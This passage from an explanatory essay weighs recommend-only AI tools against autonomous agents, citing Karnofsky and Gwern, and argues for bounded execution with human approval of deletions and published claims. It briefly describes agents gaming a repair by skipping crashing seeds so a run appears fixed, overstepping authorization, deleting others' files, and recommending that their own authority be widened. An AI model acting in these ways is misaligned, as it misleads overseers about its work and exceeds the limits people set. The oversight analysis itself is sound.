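To collect more data, the software records each failed run, whether the user asked the assistant for help, and whether a new run finished. It then asks the user whether the suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no answers to report yet, and most users so far have been the developers and people who already know the system.

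This record would be a good start, but a run can finish even when the repair was bad. If the agent fixed the crash in the comparison of A and B by skipping the three seeds that crashed, the workflow would complete and the user might well click "fixed it". Before granting autopilot, someone should also check a sample of repairs for changes to the data, the scoring or the set of planned runs.

### Tools that only recommend

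An alternative to all these gates is to let AI recommend and leave every action to people. Karnofsky (2012) made an influential case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. A "tool" and an "agent" can both start by calculating the best action. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that the tool would be far safer and still extremely useful.

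In the 2016 reply *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that such tools will lose out to agents because they are slower and learn less efficiently. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall pace. An agent that chooses its own next experiment can also learn more from fewer measurements than a system given a fixed set of data.

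How much speed matters depends on the task. A two-minute approval adds about 0.3% to a ten-hour training job if someone is available to give it. Requiring the same approval for every call would make an agent that relies on a thousand small tool calls too slow to be useful. Speed is therefore a strong reason not to require approval for reading files and running tests, but a weak one for publishing a claim.

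The learning argument for giving agents authority is less convincing. The Toronto agent beat a random order in replays with tight budgets, but a tool could have recommended the same sequence to a chemist who started each step. The agent's advantage was that it could work unattended for more than eight hours, which is again a matter of speed.

Gwern also argues that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped in 19.2% of runs, so at present the assumption doesn't hold reliably.

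Gwern's objection to relying on human review is stronger. A recommendation can leave out an important drawback, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. If nobody reads a list of files to delete, an honest mistake in it does the same damage as a deceptive entry, so the risk remains even if tools have no reason to deceive their users, as Karnofsky expected.

Both arguments allow bounded execution, in which the agent acts freely on some things and only recommends on others. The separation Karnofsky described still exists in current agents between a model's request and its execution, where a gate can be placed. Karnofsky also anticipated loosening controls gradually. A tool that needed more data could start with a small set of safe ways to collect it, and people could skip particular reviews once those steps clearly worked as intended.

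For the 24-run study, bounded execution looks better than either recommendation alone or full authority. If the tool could only recommend, the researcher would have to start every job through the weekend, for little extra safety once the plan is approved. An agent with full authority could delete a colleague's models to save a few minutes. Mistakes would do the most harm in deletions, changes to the plan and published claims, and these are rare enough for a person to decide each one.

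An agent's recommendation to widen its own authority needs particular care. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that it carry out the plan itself, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. An agent asked how to finish the 24 runs sooner might suggest that the researcher let it clear storage without asking. The suggestion could be sensible, but the researcher should judge it by the agent's record of supervised deletions and the harm a wrong deletion would do.
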